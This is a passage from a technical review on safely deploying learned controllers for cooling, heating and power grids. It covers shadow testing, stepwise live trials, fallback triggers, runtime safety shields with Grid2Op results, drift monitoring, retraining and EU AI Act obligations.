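This is a plan, and the paper's results all come from the simulator.

Shadow running is a good way to find controller inputs that are missing, late or in the wrong unit. A day of it would have revealed the two missing inputs in the Madrid house. It also shows whether the controller is making implausible choices, such as jumping back and forth or often hitting the edge of the permitted range.

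Shadow running can't verify a policy's performance, because the plant never responds to the policy's actions, although Naug and colleagues expect it to let operators do so without risk. In the fan-cooled hall, the controller trained on the straight-line simulator would keep outputting 32 per cent while the old controller held the fans near 80 per cent and the aisle stayed near 25.5 °C. Engineers would notice that 32 per cent is far outside the normal range, but 50 per cent, which is safe and would save most of the fan power, would look just as unusual.

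The shadow controller also receives only the conditions that the old controller produces, so a shadow test can't show how it would react to an aisle at 29 °C, or whether its reactions would make the temperature swing. The controller that reacted eleven times as strongly as the old one would look forceful in shadow, but only a live test could show whether the temperature swings it causes die out or grow. A physical test system, as in the second phase, shows a real response, although a small system may respond differently from a full data centre.

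Operators may also want to read the policy before using it. Naug and colleagues trained a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings, to imitate their cooling-tower policy. Its first questions are about the outdoor wet-bulb temperature (which reflects humidity as well as heat) and the temperature of the cooled water, which makes physical sense. But the tree has 1,695 nodes, too many to check by hand. It also scored 370, compared with the policy's 397. The conventional controller scored 360 in a similar test, so the tree seems to have kept only about a quarter of the improvement. A fixed weekly schedule, like the one Goldfeder and colleagues extracted from a learned policy, is much easier to check.

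### Small steps on the real plant

The first live test should limit the harm the controller can do if it is wrong. Engineers can keep its setpoints within a fixed range, cap the size of each change, and start with only part of the plant. The operator of the two Chinese server rooms started with four cooling units in each.

Small steps can expose a simulator error before it becomes dangerous. Suppose the operators of the fan-cooled hall let the fan speed fall by five percentage points at a time and wait for the temperature to settle after each step. At 75 per cent, the aisle is 0.03 °C warmer than the simulator predicts, too little to notice. The error grows to 0.13 °C at 70 per cent and 0.32 °C at 65. If the operators have agreed to stop when the error passes 0.3 °C, they stop at 65 per cent, with the aisle at 27.2 °C, almost 3 °C below its limit. At that speed, the fans already use 46 per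 cent less power than at 80 per cent.

This works because the error grows gradually, but some problems give no such warning. A chiller may run normally until it trips, and a boiler wall may corrode for months without affecting the readings that operators compare. A range that is safe in spring may be unsafe in a heatwave or when the servers are busier, so each new season and load needs its own test.

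The system also needs a rule for returning to the conventional controller. The trigger should use measured temperatures, because a trigger based on the simulator would share the simulator's errors. It must also leave the conventional controller enough time to act. If an aisle can warm by 0.2 °C a minute and the system checks it every five minutes, it could warm by 1 °C between checks. If the conventional controller then needs another five minutes to stop the rise, the trigger has to be at least 2 °C below the limit. With underfloor heating, switching back may not help for hours, because the floor is already warm.

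Gokhale and colleagues used a simple form of this protection in their eight flats, where their system overrode any action that could take a room more than 1 °C from the occupants' setting. This was a sensible precaution because they had no established way to test the learned component in advance. They name this gap as a priority for future work.

### A shield that looks one step ahead

A *runtime shield* checks each proposed action just before the equipment carries it out, and replaces any that look unsafe. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one in Grid2Op, a power-grid simulator. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead and blocks the action if it would load any line above 98 per cent of its thermal limit. The controller then does nothing in that step.

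In the hardest test on a small grid, a power line failed and the controller had to keep the grid running for 200 steps. The table shows averages over 20 runs. A peak loading above 1 means a line exceeded its limit. The hierarchical policy chooses among a few broad changes to the network.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
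| The same with the shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with the shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the ordinary policy's survival time, but the average peak on the lines was still 14 per cent over the limit, even though Malik describes safety as a hard constraint that holds however poor the policy is. This is probably because blocking an action leaves the grid as it is, which doesn't help if the failed line has already overloaded another.

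On a larger grid, all four versions of the controller survived all 200 steps, so the test couldn't show that the shield improved survival. The shield reduced the hierarchical policy's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but the ordinary policy reached 0.88 without a shield. Malik doesn't report results for a controller that always does nothing, which would show how hard the tests were. The text still contains a note about inserting the figures and describes the shield's replacement action in two different ways, so the paper looks unfinished and its numbers are best treated as provisional.

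The shield also made its predictions with the same model that served as the grid, an advantage that no real grid can offer. Malik acknowledges that a real deployment would need a fast, reliable substitute for that model. If engineers use the training simulator, the shield will share its errors. In the fan-cooled hall, a shield based on the straight-line simulator would approve 32 per cent fan speed, because the simulated aisle settles exactly at the 30 °C limit. It would rarely block anything, since the policy learned to satisfy the same limit in the same simulator. Malik treats a low number of blocked actions as a sign that the policy has learned to act safely, but here it would only show that the policy and the shield agree.

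A better shield would use information the training did not, such as a separate physical model with conservative constants or a rule based on measured temperatures. It may also need to look more than one step ahead, because with slow equipment or overloads that spread after a delay, an action that is safe for one step often leaves no safe action afterwards.

### Watching for drift, and refitting

A controller that passes all these tests can still become unsuitable as the plant changes. Engineers can watch for this by continuing to run the simulator alongside the plant, feeding it the actions the equipment actually carries out, and tracking the difference between predicted and measured values. Small changes take time to detect. If the daily average error varies randomly by about 0.3 °C, it takes around 36 days to tell a lasting shift of 0.1 °C from chance with 95 per cent confidence, and longer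 if each day's error tends to resemble the previous day's.

Engineers should track how hard the equipment works to hold a given temperature, because a change in the plant can go unnoticed if they watch only the temperature. Suppose dirt on a cooling coil increases the hall's temperature rise by 10 per cent at every fan speed. The controller can still hold the aisle at 28 °C, but the fans now run at 66 per cent instead of 60 and use a third more power. A drifting sensor can look like a change in the plant, so engineers need to compare sensors with each other before blaming the coil.

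Foobot also compares periods with similar conditions, such as weather, from before and after the new controller took over. This can show whether the new controller does better, but no two periods match exactly.

When the errors grow, engineers can refit the simulator with data from the new controller. These data cover the plant's current operating conditions, but the simulator may still be wrong elsewhere. Suppose the operators in the hall stopped at 65 per cent and refitted the straight line to data from speeds between 65 and 85 per cent. The new line would put the slowest safe speed at 39 per cent instead of 32, but the real aisle would still reach 33.5 °C at that speed. After refitting, the operators would still have to continue in small steps or use an equation with the right shape.

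Once the new controller takes over, its choices generate the logged data, making it the new behaviour policy. If it always makes the same choice in the same conditions, engineers won't be able to use importance sampling to evaluate the next policy. Making small random changes to its settings and recording their probabilities avoids this problem. Keeping some older data from rare conditions, such as heatwaves, also helps, provided the equipment hasn't changed so much that the data are misleading.

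Each retrained policy is a new controller and should go through the checks again. Frequent retraining makes this difficult. Gokhale and colleagues retrained their networks every day, which leaves no time for weeks of shadow testing. Automatic tests on recent records can catch some bad updates, but the fixed limits and the fallback have to protect the plant from the rest.

### Legal requirements

Annex III of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The requirements for such systems include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. The definition may cover a shield that protects the equipment but not a controller that only saves energy. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters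 Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed these obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new date is fixed, and that the rules will generally cover a system already in service by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Government guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical plant, is mostly voluntary. In December 2025, cyber-security agencies in the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles that advise operators to keep people in charge of such AI systems and to plan for their failure.
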